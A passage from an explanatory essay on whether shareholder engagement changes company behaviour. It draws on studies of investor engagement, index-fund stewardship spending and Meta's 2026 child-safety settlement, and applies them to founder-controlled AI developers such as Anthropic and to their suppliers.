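The FRC would answer that investors strongly supported the code when they were consulted. It expects the new version to shorten their reports by 20–30%, which could leave staff more time to talk to companies. The new version has been in force for less than a year, so it's too early to test this. It's also hard to know how investors would have behaved without a code, since private talks leave few public records. Still, the FRC has promised not to remove any existing signatory over its 2026 application, so an investor that does nothing faces no penalty from the FRC yet.

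### Do private talks change companies?

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises the most encouraging evidence, a study by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li that used the records of a large institutional investor committed to responsible investment. Between 1999 and 2009 the investor made 2,152 attempts to change something at 613 American companies, and 18% of them succeeded. A success took two or three rounds of contact and nearly a year and a half on average.

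Environmental and social requests took more rounds of contact than governance requests and succeeded less often, 13% of the time compared with 24%. The investor was more successful when it worked with other active investors, particularly on environmental and social requests, and when the company had a reputation to protect.

In the year after the investor first made contact, the companies' shares returned 2.3 percentage points more than those of companies of similar size. The difference was 7.1 points when the engagement succeeded, and there was no clear reaction when it failed. Profitability also improved more after successes than after failures. Karakaş interprets this as a sign that active owners make managers less short-sighted and reduce harm to outsiders.

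The share returns are weaker evidence that engagement works than they appear, because a well-run company may be both more willing to accept a reasonable request and more likely to do well over the next year without one. CFA Institute's *Active Ownership (Digest Summary)* (2013), which covers an earlier draft, adds that the results come from one investor in one period and that a less skilled team might not repeat them.

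Some of the successes were also modest. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) mentions that Apple announced new environmental initiatives, Yahoo! made new commitments on human rights and free expression, and the manufacturer Illinois Tool Works introduced a social responsibility report. A company can publish such a report without reducing the harm it causes.

An AI developer would be a difficult target for shareholder engagement. According to the CFA Institute's summary, companies were more likely to agree to shareholders' requests if they had plenty of cash and spent little on research and equipment. Anthropic has the cash, but it spends enormous sums on research and equipment. A developer's concern for its reputation would help shareholders mainly with dangers that customers had heard about.

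Heath and colleagues asked more broadly whether companies behave better when socially responsible funds own more of them. Such funds tend to buy well-behaved companies, so a simple comparison would make them look effective even if they did nothing. To get around this, the researchers used the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to mutual funds. A fund that barely earns an extra star attracts more money than a nearly identical fund that barely misses it. The fund then uses the money to buy more shares in the companies it favours, for reasons unrelated to what those companies have done.

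The study covers 2010 to 2019 and uses 18 measures, including pollution, workplace injuries and employees' ratings of their employers. More money from socially responsible funds didn't significantly change any of them, even two or three years later. The researchers checked that their method could have detected a meaningful improvement. In their sample, 81% of the funds said they pressed companies to behave better, but these had no more effect than the rest.

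Both studies can be right, since a large, skilled investor may win concessions while the average fund achieves nothing. But the less hopeful study, by Heath and colleagues, is the better guide to harm because it measured injuries and pollution, while most of the concessions in the other study were at least one step removed from such things. Heath and colleagues blame the funds' lack of results on incentives. Savers choose funds partly by ratings, and owning good companies raises a fund's rating more than improving bad ones does.

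### What index funds spend on stewardship

*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, by Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, argues that the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have strong reasons to spend too little on stewardship and defer too much to the managers of the companies they invest in. According to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*, Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock spent less than $5,000 and four working days a year on stewardship for each billion dollars it had invested in a company, and that Vanguard and State Street each spent less than $2,500 and two days.

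Asset managers have little financial reason to spend money on stewardship, even when it would benefit their clients. A manager might hold $1 billion of one company's shares and charge a yearly fee of 0.05%. If stewardship raised the value of those shares by 1%, the clients would gain $10 million, but the manager would collect only another $5,000 a year in fees. Rivals' funds that hold the same shares would get the same 1% gain without spending anything. A manager may also be reluctant to criticise a company to which it hopes to sell retirement plans.

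Index funds may soon own about $24 billion of Anthropic at the offering price. At BlackRock's estimated rate, all of them together would spend less than 96 working days a year on stewardship of the company, and less than $120,000, which is about a quarter of what Anthropic pays the chair of its trust.

Index fund managers would probably devote more time to so prominent a company, since these figures are averages. Defenders of index funds can also point out that stewardship takes little extra work to repeat. A firm that decides to oppose directors who refuse outside safety testing can work out the policy once and apply it to every AI developer it owns. Its votes count the same however little time it spent deciding how to cast them. This defence is reasonable for simple questions, but the firm would need specialists to judge whether a developer's tests are any good, and four days a year would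 cover little of their work.

### Meta and child safety

Meta's shareholders spent years trying to raise the issue of child safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. A group of American states then sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks from the public. Meta denied the accusations but agreed to settle in August 2026, in the second week of the trial.

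Most accounts put Meta's maximum payment at $18 billion over ten years, though NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives $17 billion. According to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026), about $12.7 billion is due to the states, and the other $5.3 billion depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. Meta must also limit teenagers to two hours a day and block their use at night unless a parent lifts the limits. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company and can report to the states.

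The settlement has large gaps. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) notes that teenagers will still get the feed designed to hold their attention unless they opt out, and the money goes to state governments, not affected families.

Could shareholders have achieved any of this earlier? They could not have won a vote, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority. The published result of such a vote also hides what other shareholders think. If the founder opposes a proposal and everyone votes, then

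support among other shareholders = total support / (1 − founder's share of the vote).

For example, if a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and it gets 24% of the total, a newspaper would report a heavy defeat, even though 60% of the other votes were in favour.

A result like that can embarrass directors, but it may exaggerate how much shareholders are willing to give up. Heath and colleagues cite a study by Michaely, Ordonez-Calafi and Rubio, which found that socially responsible funds support environmental and social proposals that are unlikely to pass but oppose those that their votes could decide. At a company like Meta, no proposal can pass against the founder's wishes, so funds can please their clients by voting for child safety proposals there without giving anything up.

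Even a majority vote would only have been advisory, so shareholders could realistically have won information at most. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified at the trial that Meta's own studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted in public. An honest report on those studies, several years earlier, might have alarmed parents, regulators and investors. But a report written by Meta might just have repeated its public claims. The states could question executives under oath, and the settlement now gives an outsider access to the company.

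The votes may still have helped indirectly. Once shareholders have raised a danger at several annual meetings, directors can hardly claim they weren't warned. That could matter in court, though there is no sign in the published accounts of the settlement that it did here.

Meta's shareholders might not have been richer if Zuckerberg had listened. If Meta pays the full $18 billion in equal yearly instalments, the settlement has a present value of about $14 billion at a 5% discount rate, less than the profit of around $16 billion that Meta made in a single quarter. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". If the features that kept teenagers online had earned Meta more than it will eventually pay, a patient owner who cared only about money would have kept those features too.

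Meta's final bill will be higher, since thousands of other cases against social media companies continue. In New Mexico alone, a jury and a judge have ordered it to pay nearly $1 billion. But the harm to children didn't cost the company close to these sums until the states sued. Shareholders could warn Meta about that cost but could not impose it.

### What shareholders could do about AI

A proposal would do no better at the founder-controlled AI developers. Elon Musk has 85% of the votes at SpaceX, so a safety proposal supported by half of the other votes would get about 7.5% of the total. The same level of support at Anthropic would produce about 25%. Anthropic's public shareholders couldn't remove the board either, because the trust and the founders control the board's seats.

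Shareholders may have more influence at the companies that supply Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so a shareholder proposal could win a majority, and directors can lose their seats. Both companies sell access to Anthropic's models, so shareholders could ask them to offer a new model only after independent evaluators have finished testing it. The request would reach Anthropic through these companies, without a vote at its own shareholder meeting.

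A supplier that agreed to stricter testing might lose business to one that didn't. The states faced a similar problem with Meta, which could lose teenagers to TikTok, and they dealt with it partly by making some of the terms depend on what Meta's competitors do. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat adopt similar measures, the default limit for teenagers on Meta's apps falls from two hours to one, and Meta pays more. Large investors could likewise ask Amazon, Microsoft and Google at the same time to each promise stricter testing if the others agree. These investors own shares in all three, so they would lose little if customers moved from one to another. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin could still vote the proposal down at Google's parent company.
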